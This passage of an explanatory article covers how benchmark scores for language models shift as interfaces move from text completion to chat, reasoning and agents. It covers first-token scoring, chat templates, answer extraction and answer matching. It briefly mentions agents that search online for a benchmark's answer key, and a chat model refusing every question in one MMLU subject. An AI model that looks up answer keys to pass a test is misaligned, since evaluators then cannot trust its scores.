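# How AI benchmarks become obsolete when the way models are used changes

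## What a benchmark score depends on, and how models have changed

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with rules for presenting them to a model and scoring its answers. The word comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove in a surface as a reference point for measuring height (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Developers use benchmark scores to compare and market models. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models to classify as carrying systemic risk.

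The best-known benchmarks of recent years test language models, which take in text and predict the next token, a word or part of one. Anyone writing such a test has to assume how a question will reach the model and where the answer will appear. Those assumptions have quickly become outdated, but many of the test items have not changed. In 2020 the leading models continued a piece of text. By 2023 most people used them through a chat window. From late 2024 they wrote out long working before answering, and now they also run programs, search the web and edit files.

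### What goes into a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Someone who runs the benchmark must also make other choices, starting with how to turn each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives.

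Multiple-choice questions are commonly presented in one of two formats. The cloze format shows only the question and the word "Answer:", and the scorer checks how well each option fits as a continuation. The other format lists the options with letters and expects a letter in reply. It comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test with four options per question across 57 subjects. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tried both formats on GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model, which is trained only to continue text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the letter format, roughly the same as random guessing. Its completions showed that it was not following the letter format. Biderman and colleagues add that if the letter format had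 been standard in 2020, researchers could easily have decided that the model's training data was garbage.

A score also depends on how the scorer reads the model's answer, and there are two main methods. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and the scorer takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The alternative is to let the model write and use a rule to find the answer in the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much the score depends on that rule. Verma had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, then applied three extraction rules to the same responses. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a fixed final-answer marker gave 87.87%. Looking for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because that rule sometimes picked up a number from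 the middle of the working. In another of Verma's experiments, limiting the length of the response lowered the score even more. The same model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

An evaluation harness is the program that implements these choices: it loads the items, builds the prompts, sends them to the model and turns the replies into a score. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness, cite a comparison in which three independent implementations of MMLU produced widely different scores and ranked the models differently. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

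Some settings have very little effect on scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, for four commercial chat models on two benchmarks. The widest spread in scores was 1.6 points. The large differences come from the interface, which is how the question goes in and how the answer comes out.

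### One question through four interfaces

An easy multiple-choice question might ask which planet orbits the Sun in the shortest time, with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth.

Researchers had little trouble reading answers from BERT, Google's 2018 model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that researchers trained such models further on each task and gave them an output layer that could produce only the permitted answers. Benchmarks of the period, such as GLUE and SuperGLUE, assume a known training set and a fixed list of labels.

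OpenAI's GPT-3 broke with that arrangement in 2020. Developers sent it a text through the Completions API and got a continuation back. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) dates the API's introduction to June 2020. GPT-3 was a base model, and a base model given the planet question may well continue with another quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps because, according to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a base model can have trouble inferring the task from a short prompt alone.

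The other remedy was to stop the model from writing at all. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made up of the tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, the harness computes

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

and takes the option with the highest total. Every token adds a negative number to the sum, so long options tend to lose to short ones, and harnesses often divide by the option's length to compensate. With lettered options only one token needs scoring, the letter itself, and the method becomes first-token scoring. The letters need not be likely in absolute terms. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 4%, the other three letters 1% each, and the remaining 93% to tokens that are not options at all. The harness records B, and the model gets the point.

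Wang and colleagues think this was a reasonable way to test models like GPT-3, which followed instructions so badly that nobody could interpret their free text. Ranking the options still gave a usable answer. Biderman and colleagues think the method is still useful for small or weak models, which may rank the right option first even if they can't write a decent answer. The method also suits base models because they are trained to predict the next token. After several solved examples that each end in a letter, a base model would most likely write a letter.

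Chat models reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and reply in conversation. OpenAI opened its chat models to developers in March 2023, and by 6 July the chat service accounted for 97% of the company's API GPT usage, ITPro reports. That month, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced that it would retire older Completions models and advised developers to move to chat.

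The planet question now sits inside a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. A typical reply would be "The planet with the shortest year is Mercury, so the answer is B", which starts with the token "The". A harness that scores the first token can still compare the probabilities left for A, B, C and D, but their order may have little to do with planets. "A" can rank first merely because many English sentences start with that word. Asking for a bare letter does not reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues explicitly told models to reply with a single letter, the Llama 2 chat models still began with a space, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Scoring the second or third token instead was slightly more robust, but still less robust than using the written answers. They conclude that the probabilities have become less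 appropriate to score, since a chat model can simply state its choice. Many companies also withhold the probabilities for their commercial models or limit access to them.

Reasoning models, chat models trained to write out long working before they answer, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Such a model might list the orbital periods of all four planets and recheck them before it answers B. The answer may come thousands of tokens into the output, after the working has named every wrong option. A length limit that leaves plenty of room for a one-letter answer can cut the model off before it gives one. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and capped the output at 256 tokens, the working used up all of them, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. The score also depends on how much reasoning the evaluator allows, so a reported score is incomplete without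 that setting.

Agents have no such clear starting date. Developers were connecting chat models to tools in 2023, and by 2025 agents that write and run code were ordinary products. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking an action with a tool, seeing the result, and choosing the next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. An agent with a search tool can look up the planet, so the question now tests searching instead of recall, and a weak model with a good search tool may beat a strong model without one. An agent may even find the benchmark's answer key. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists searching online for benchmark answers among the shortcuts evaluators should watch for.

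With the tasks people give to agents, graders again have to look for the answer in a different place. On its engineering blog, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state it leaves behind. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

Few benchmarks were designed for the interface people now use to run them. Biderman and colleagues placed some well-known benchmarks on a timeline with BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For all of these benchmarks except MMLU and the mathematics set MATH, people commonly tested text-generating models in a way that differed from the original paper's method. Often no official version exists for the newer models, so each team has to create its own.

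### Four ways for a test to lose its value

Whether an adapted test is still good depends on its validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use tests to measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. A score alone doesn't show that a test is valid. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, point out that a studious scholar and the answer key both get 100% on an exam, though only the scholar understands the subject. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

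People call a benchmark outdated for at least four different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Saturation is the most familiar way for a benchmark to become obsolete. The best models all score so close to the maximum the test allows that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saxon and colleagues described GSM8K this way in 2024, when GPT-4 came close to 100% with some prompting tricks. A saturated test may be free of errors, give accurate scores and still rank weaker models well.

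Format mismatch is the loss of validity that occurs when a test assumes a different interface from the one the model was built for. The standard example is scoring a chat model on its first token. The mismatch usually lowers scores, because a correct answer in the wrong place gets no credit, but it can also raise them, as with the agent that looks up the planet. Strict output requirements can cause similar harm even when the test and the model use the same interface. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of the benchmarks require specific output formats that can themselves be hard for models.

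Contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's format falls on the border between contamination and format mismatch. Biderman and colleagues describe people who fine-tuned models to suit the exact format of a public leaderboard, down to the separator tokens. Those models need not have seen any of the answers, but their scores rose relative to those of models without this tuning.

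Faulty items have a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a missing piece. For example, three of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval lack the example tests that all the others have. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and a score well above that suggests the model had access to them.

Of the four, only saturation is about telling models apart, a distinction that discussions of old benchmarks tend to miss. A benchmark can produce a wide spread of scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, if a harness takes the first token of every reply as the answer, a knowledge benchmark can end up ranking chat models by how readily they open with a letter. Conversely, a test of simple arithmetic on which every leading model scores 99% may measure simple arithmetic extremely well and still be useless for choosing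 between them. Harder questions would make the arithmetic test useful for comparing models again, but they would not fix the scoring problem in the knowledge benchmark.

### A ranking that reverses

Format mismatch can do worse than add noise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has four options per question. A base model can solve 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest, so it scores 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70%. A chat model can solve 70%, and its written answers score 70 + 30 × ¼ = 77.5%, which is 7.5 points better.

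If both models are scored by first token instead, the base model still scores 70%, because a base model's letter probabilities are a fair reading of its answer. Suppose that on a random 30% of items, the chat model's first-token probabilities are unrelated to what it would write. It scores at chance, 25%, on those items, so its total becomes 0.7 × 77.5 + 0.3 × 25 = 61.75%. The base model now leads by 8.25 points, whereas the chat model led by 7.5 points under the correct reading.

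| How the harness reads the answers (invented figures) | Base model | Chat model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model through a channel that suits it | 70% | 77.5% | Chat model |
| First token, misreading the chat model on 30% of items | 70% | 61.75% | Base model |
| First token, misreading both models on 30% of items | 56.5% | 61.75% | Chat model |

It takes much less than 30% to reverse the order. If the harness misreads a share $m$ of the chat model's items, its score is $77.5 - 52.5m$, which drops below 70 once $m$ passes one in seven. Random letters would still match the written answer a quarter of the time, so misreading one in seven items would produce a visible disagreement of about 11%. Wang and colleagues found disagreement on between 10% and 57% of items in four real chat models. Real disagreements are not random in this way, so the arithmetic does not predict how much any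 real model would lose, but it does suggest that disagreement at the rates they found could reverse a ranking.

In the last row of the table, the harness misreads both models' answers equally often, so both scores are too low but the models are ranked correctly. An interface that lowers scores can still be used to compare models if it affects them all equally.

Educational and psychological testing has a name for this condition, measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes the definition that Meredith gave in 1993. A score $X$ is invariant across groups $g$ if

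$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $\xi$ is the ability in question and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers of equal ability, in other words, knowing someone's group should tell you nothing more about their score. A mathematics exam with long English word problems fails this if half the class reads English poorly. The invented test fails it as well. Under first-token scoring a base model that knew 70% of the answers would get 77.5%, and the chat model that knows 70% gets 61.75%.

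*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) counts the interface, tools and memory among the "measurement conditions" of a score. In its example, which doesn't involve multiple choice, a prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

Giving every model the same prompt and settings does not guarantee invariance, which requires the treatment to have the same effect on each model. The chat model and the base model in the second row of the table were treated identically, but the treatment affected them differently. NAAIMES sensibly recommends that the criteria for scoring outputs always be the same, while the prompt and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. However, the comparison becomes unequal again if an evaluator spends a week tuning prompts for one model and an hour for another.

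A fixed adjustment cannot correct the scores afterwards, because the gap between scoring methods varies by model. Verma ran the same 1,000 MMLU questions on Qwen3-14B in several ways. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers in a chat and 75.8% under ordinary log-likelihood scoring with a plain-text prompt and five solved examples, so neither method was itself the problem. It scored 21.1%, below chance, when Verma took the answer from first-letter probabilities with a chat template. The gap between written answers and probabilities read with the template was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B.

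## Experiments on multiple-choice questions, from text completion to chat

In 2023 a public dispute arose over the MMLU scores of two families of open base models, Meta's LLaMA and its newer rival Falcon. Hugging Face, the main host of open models, then ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its score for LLaMA did not match the one in the LLaMA paper. Analytics India Magazine reported that critics called the paper's figure irreproducible, and that Yao Fu of the Allen Institute found LLaMA ahead of Falcon when both ran without special prompting.

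Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a comparison of three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU, each tried on the same set of models. The programs were the code released with MMLU, EleutherAI's evaluation harness and HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford. Both the scores and the order of the models changed with the program, a result that Biderman and colleagues cite.

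Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, explain how two of the programs differ. The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the four option letters as the next token. The harness computed the probability of each whole option and chose the most probable one. Lyu and colleagues tried both methods on ten models. Mistral-7B, a base model, scored 38.5% on MMLU by letter and 59.7% by whole option, a gap of 21 points with the same weights and questions.

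The problems with MMLU scores continued after the dispute. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) said that scores were hard to compare because developers were using non-standard prompts. It published its own results using one simple prompt, along with every raw prediction. Hugging Face now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models, as archived.

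### First letters and written answers

A chat model can state its choice in words, so a tester can check whether its letter probabilities agree with what it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, did this for six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They put each question to each model ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They determined the model's choice both by first-token scoring and by letting it write a response, from which a classifier picked out the choice. The classifier, which they trained on hand-labelled responses to survey questions, got 99% of a test sample right, whereas simple string matching got 55%.

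On MMLU they told the models to "only give a single letter", and the results were as follows.

| Chat model | Readings disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
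| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The smallest Llama model's written answer differed from its top-ranked letter on more than half the questions, yet the two accuracy scores are only 6.1 points apart because the errors partly cancel. On some questions only the written answer is right, on others only the letter is, and on others both are wrong but different. Comparing only the scores therefore misses most of the disagreement.

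The other dataset was OpinionQA, which turns Pew Research Center survey questions into multiple-choice prompts. Wang and colleagues kept 414 questions about public issues. These have no right answers, so only the disagreement rate applies, which reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. On this dataset, they also varied the instruction. The mildest version asked the model to select one option, a firmer one asked for a single letter only, and the firmest told it to start its answer with a letter. Firmer wording reduced the disagreement for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

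A fourth version showed the expected format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C", but for five of the six models, the first-token and written answers disagreed more often than under the firmest instruction. With Llama 2 70B, C had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the firmest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. Since the MMLU runs used only the single-letter instruction, the study doesn't show how much the wording would have changed accuracy.

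Refusals account for a large part of the disagreement on OpinionQA, but much of it remains when they are excluded. Llama 2 7B declined to answer 51.4% of the survey questions (the match with its MMLU disagreement rate is a coincidence). More surprisingly, it also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. It therefore scored zero on that subject when graded by its text, while first-token scoring still gave it points for letters it would never have shown a user. Which result is right depends on what the tester wants to know. A user who asks those questions gets no answer, so a zero describes the product fairly, but testers learn little from it about what the model could have answered without its safety training.

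First-token scores are also less stable. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured how much each model's choice moved, using the entropy of its answers:

$$H = -\sum_{i} P(a_i)\log_2 P(a_i)$$

Here $P(a_i)$ is the share of runs in which the model chose answer $a_i$. The value is 0 if the model always picks the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. For Llama 2 7B, the average was 1.04 when answers were read from the first token and 0.68 when they were read from the text. For Google's Gemma 7B, the averages were 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B, which usually began with a letter as instructed, averaged 0.52 with both methods. Typos and swapped words produced similar results.

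First-token scores can be corrected for a model's bias toward particular letters. Wang and colleagues tried PriDe, one of the best correction methods. For the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, the written answers were still less biased by option position than the corrected scores. The correction can remove a bias toward A, but it can't make the letter probabilities reflect the answer the model would have written in a sentence.

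### A result that points the other way

Lyu and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, letter probabilities matched the model's own free text more often in the chat version than in the base version, the opposite of what one might expect. On MMLU, agreement rose from 69.3% in the base version to 81.4% in the chat version for the smallest Llama 2 model, from 59.1% to 76.2% for the middle one, and from 76.4% to 84.5% for the largest. Agreement fell only for the Mistral pair, from 43.5% in the base model to 39.2% in the chat model.

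Agreement was probably low because a base model's free text is a poor standard for comparison. Lyu and colleagues gave no solved examples, which base models often need before they commit to an option. The low agreement therefore reflects the text as much as the probabilities. The result doesn't justify letter scoring for chat models, but it does show that a tester can't determine from disagreement alone whether the text or the probabilities are at fault.

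Lyu and colleagues report 81.4% agreement on MMLU for Llama 2 7B Chat, whereas *My Answer is C* reports 51.4% disagreement, which means only 48.6% agreement. The prompts may explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested this. Lyu and colleagues ended theirs with "The correct answer is" and looked at the next token, where a letter fits naturally. *My Answer is C* let the model begin its reply however it liked. With Lyu and colleagues' prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 41.3% by letter and 40.0% by text, so the letter method no longer underrated it. If this explanation is right, ending the prompt with those four words removes most of the disagreement that had looked like a property of chat models.

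Lyu and colleagues put one to five solved examples before each question of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. For all four models they tried, this moved the letter and option probabilities further from what the models wrote without examples. Benchmark prompts often include solved examples, but people rarely include them when chatting with a model.

All the models in these experiments came out in 2023 or early 2024, and today's chat models follow instructions far better. But newer open models still have the problem. In Verma's 2026 runs, Qwen3-14B scored below chance on MMLU when a letter reading was combined with a chat template.

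### Reading the text badly

Letting the model write its own answer helps only if the scoring rule works on what it writes. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked nine models 400 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset with short free-form answers and no options. Every prompt contained five solved examples, and the chat models were also told to answer in a few words. People then graded the answers, and their grades could be compared with those from exact match, a common rule that accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer.

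| Model pair | Exact match, base | Exact match, chat | Human grading, base | Human grading, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.75% | 24.00% | 62.25% | 56.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.00% | 0.25% | 72.75% | 56.50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.75% | 36.25% | 83.75% | 72.25% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.50% | 20.25% | 71.75% | 60.75% |

Human graders marked 226 of Llama 2 13B Chat's 400 answers correct, but exact match scoring counted only one of those as correct. The format accounts for most of the gap between base and chat models in exact match scores.

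Formatting does not account for the whole gap, because the base models still lead by 6 to 16 points under human grading. To check whether the prompt simply suited base models better, Thakur and colleagues went through the errors of the two 70B models by hand. The chat model gave no more garbled or off-topic answers than the base model, but it gave more answers that were plausible and wrong. Asked for the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the base model correctly named Sunil Gavaskar, while the chat model named Sachin Tendulkar. Thakur and colleagues conclude that chat training caused the models to lose some factual knowledge. A tester who adjusted the scores as if formatting explained the whole gap would therefore hide a real loss of knowledge.

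### What the chat template does

Using the chat template in a test can lower a chat model's scores, even though the model was trained with it. In Verma's experiments, only the scores read from letter probabilities fell sharply, but in other experiments the template has lowered scores on written answers too.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) report the most striking figures in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a study of what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. To choose a prompt for that study, they gave six instruction-tuned models 200 mathematics questions with and without the chat template, keeping the wording fixed and allowing 50 tokens for the answer. The template lowered the accuracy of all six models. Qwen3-32B fell from 40.0% to 1.0%, and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 20.5% to 2.5%. Qwen3-8B had the smallest drop, half a percentage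 point, which is one question out of 200.

The 50-token limit probably caused the drop to 1%, since the template can't have removed the model's ability to do arithmetic. A model prompted as if in a conversation tends to explain before it answers. Westerhoff and colleagues did not break down the errors in this comparison, but their other runs support this explanation. Even without a template, Qwen3-32B often began to reason and ran out of tokens before writing its answer in the required box. On the hardest questions, raising the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens increased its accuracy from 5.6% to 37.0%.

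In a larger comparison of six prompts on 10,000 questions, the same paper found that Qwen3-32B did best with a template. It scored 51.4% when a solved example appeared as an earlier exchange in the conversation, and 34.8% when the same kind of example was given in plain text. The other five models did best without a template, so a recommendation to always or never use one would have been wrong for at least one model.

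Small details of the prompt mattered as much as the template. One prompt, which Westerhoff and colleagues took from earlier work, asked for the answer in a box and showed a box with the word ANSWER inside. Qwen3-8B copied that word instead of giving a number on 43.8% of the questions. Adding one solved example, "What is 1+1?", stopped the copying and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%. Starting the model's reply for it also helped. With a template and an instruction to box the answer, Qwen3-8B left out the box 91.2% of the time and scored 5.1%. When the testers supplied the start of the reply, it always included the box and scored 31.6%.

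Some evidence suggests that templates affect more than the format. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the one behind *My Answer is C*, asked models to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. They used open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from five families. Most did worse after instruction training, but removing the template restored performance, in some cases to above the base model's level. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

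The group also found that, with the template in place, the models attended less to the user's text and more to their own reply. When the researchers forced attention back towards the user's text, the Llama model's recall rose to 93.8%, about halfway to the figure without a template, but its score on a harder reading task fell slightly. Recall was measured on a retrieval task rather than multiple-choice questions, so the result is not direct evidence about MMLU, but it does weaken the assumption that the template only marks where the question ends.

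### Tests that need access to the model

Several of the remedies above depend on access that a tester may not have. Letter scoring requires the model's token probabilities, and starting the model's reply with "The correct answer is" requires permission to write part of that reply. Anyone who downloads an open model can do both. With a commercial model, the tester can do only what the company's interface allows, and many interfaces don't provide token probabilities.

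All the comparisons between letters and text described so far used open models, mostly small ones. Testers can't measure how far first-token scoring would misjudge a commercial model that exposes no probabilities, but they can't score such a model that way either. They still use first-token scoring on open models. In 2026, Westerhoff and colleagues themselves used letter probabilities to score six instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

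Losing access to a model's probabilities affects benchmarks written for base models most. HellaSwag, from 2019, gives the beginning of a video description or a how-to article and four possible endings. Evaluators usually check which ending the model assigns the highest probability. Without probabilities, they have to list the four endings in the prompt and ask the model to pick one by number. The model can then compare the endings with each other, so it may no longer be the same test.

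In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) ran HellaSwag normally, then again with the beginning of each text removed, so that the models saw only the endings. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models they compared could pick the right ending for 18% of the items without seeing the beginning.

The endings themselves are a better explanation for the unchanged choices than memorised answers, because many of those choices were wrong, and memory of the answer key would have produced correct ones. The true endings came from existing texts, while the first GPT model wrote the false ones around 2018. Chizhov and colleagues found that 85.1% of the items have a false ending with an utterly implausible construction, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The designers had filtered the endings to keep those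 that misled the models of the day, but they no longer misled later models.

Chizhov and colleagues tested two larger models with both methods. OLMo 2 32B scored about 87% by probability and 86% when it saw the four endings and wrote a number. Without the beginnings, it scored about 65% by probability but only 50% by writing. The model therefore depended more on the beginnings when it wrote its answer, a difference that the scores on the full questions didn't reveal. Qwen 2.5 32B showed no such difference, keeping about 70% of its choices under either method when the beginnings were removed. Two models are too few to say which result is typical. The written runs also probably used the instruction-tuned versions, so the models may not have been exactly the same across methods.

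### Choosing an answer and producing one

Even when a model's multiple-choice answer is read without error, it shows only which option the model chose, and people who use chat models rarely supply four options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) bases a broader objection to the format on this point. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. A model that answers freely produces a response $R$, which is right if $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives $Q$ with one correct answer $a$ and several wrong ones $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and has to return $a$. It only needs to tell $a$ from the others, which may be possible without knowing how to answer $Q$.

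To test how well a model can do without seeing the question, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from the list of options alone. They then tested it on items it had not seen in training. The last column of the table roughly corrects for lucky guesses. It gives the share of items on which the model must have recognised the answer if it guessed blindly on all the others.

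| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Recognised, after removing luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two attempts to repair benchmarks had poor results. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make guessing harder. This worked, but it also raised the share of questions whose options give away the answer, perhaps because machine-written options have a recognisable style. Chizhov and colleagues selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to remove the faults they had found. When prompted without the question, models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended, but after training, Qwen3-4B did better on GoldenSwag. Removing the clues that people notice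 evidently left others that a model can learn.

These figures show how well a model can be trained to answer from the options alone, but an ordinary model may not exploit the options this way. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, Chandak and colleagues trained on half of its test items, so their model could learn the habits of that benchmark's writers. Without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, still more than twice the chance rate. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that also sees the question may not need such clues.

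### Answer matching

Their alternative, answer matching, has the model answer the question in its own words without seeing the options. A second model then checks the response against the reference answer. This second model only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check mathematical answers reliably and a multiple-choice version of the same problems exists. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and they compared each method's verdicts with those of the program. Their measure was Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

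$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they pass an answer on average. If both graders pass half the answers, $p_e$ is 0.5, so agreement on 63% of the items gives a $\pi$ of 0.26, and a $\pi$ of 0.97 requires agreement on 98.5%.

| How the answer is obtained and graded | Scott's $\pi$ with the program |
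|---|---|
| Most probable option, with the options hidden from the model | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades a free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches a free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches a free answer to the reference | 0.98 |

The low figure for multiple choice means that a model's success at choosing an answer is a rather weak indicator of whether it could have produced that answer. It doesn't reflect marking errors. In 85% of the conflicts, the model picked the right option, sometimes by a lucky guess, but failed to solve the problem without the options.

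Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, and answer matching put it at about 52%, but the two methods often counted different problems as solved. This shows again how an average can mislead. The near-zero result for option probabilities, at the top of the table, is a bad sign for a method that once suited base models. Chandak and colleagues suggest that newer models owe part of their ability to the working they write before answering, and this method gives them no chance to write any.

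Answers in ordinary language needed human graders, so the researchers graded 800 responses from four leading models by hand, often using web search and calculators. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models that compared responses with the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that graded without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by the strongest of them were wrong answers accepted as correct.

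On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the best of the models then scored 60%. Part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses, since guessing among four options would raise a score of 60% to 70%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop, and the rest is help that the models got from seeing the options. Chandak and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can look nearly saturated in one format and still have room for improvement in the other.

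Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and sometimes less, because models write longer responses when they are given options. They tend to solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one.

The more important limits concern which questions and tasks the method suits. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?", and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues filtered these out, so their results apply to the remaining questions, which were less than half of the original set and more weighted towards science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit translation, summaries or proofs, which have no single reference answer to match.

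They did not test whether a model could trick the matcher, for example by giving a vague response or several answers at once. This is the most serious gap, because developers will optimise for any score that people care about. As a safeguard, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that does well only under answer matching raises suspicion. The method also became possible only recently, as they say models from two years earlier were not good enough at matching to be trusted.

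### Whether rankings survive

Despite these problems, multiple-choice tests could still rank models correctly. If every model gains equally from the options, the better model still scores higher. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the answer-matching study, makes the general case for rankings in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Image classifiers that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, also did well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies did not carry over from one dataset to another, and Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

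Those classifiers all took in an image and returned one label from a fixed list, so the interface could hardly favour one model over another. Language models can reply with a paragraph of text that has to be searched for the answer, so the interface could favour some of them. The evidence on their rankings is mixed.

In *My Answer is C*, the six models rank in the same order by text and by first token, even though the two methods often disagree on individual questions. In Wang and colleagues' follow-up, adding one more model family, Gemma, changed the order. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token, the lowest of four chat models. By text it scored 50.8% and came second, ahead of two Llama models that had scored higher by first token. The likely reason is that Gemma tends to open its responses with "Answer:". In Lyu and colleagues' results, the base model Mistral-7B ranks third of ten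 on MMLU by free text and sixth by letter.

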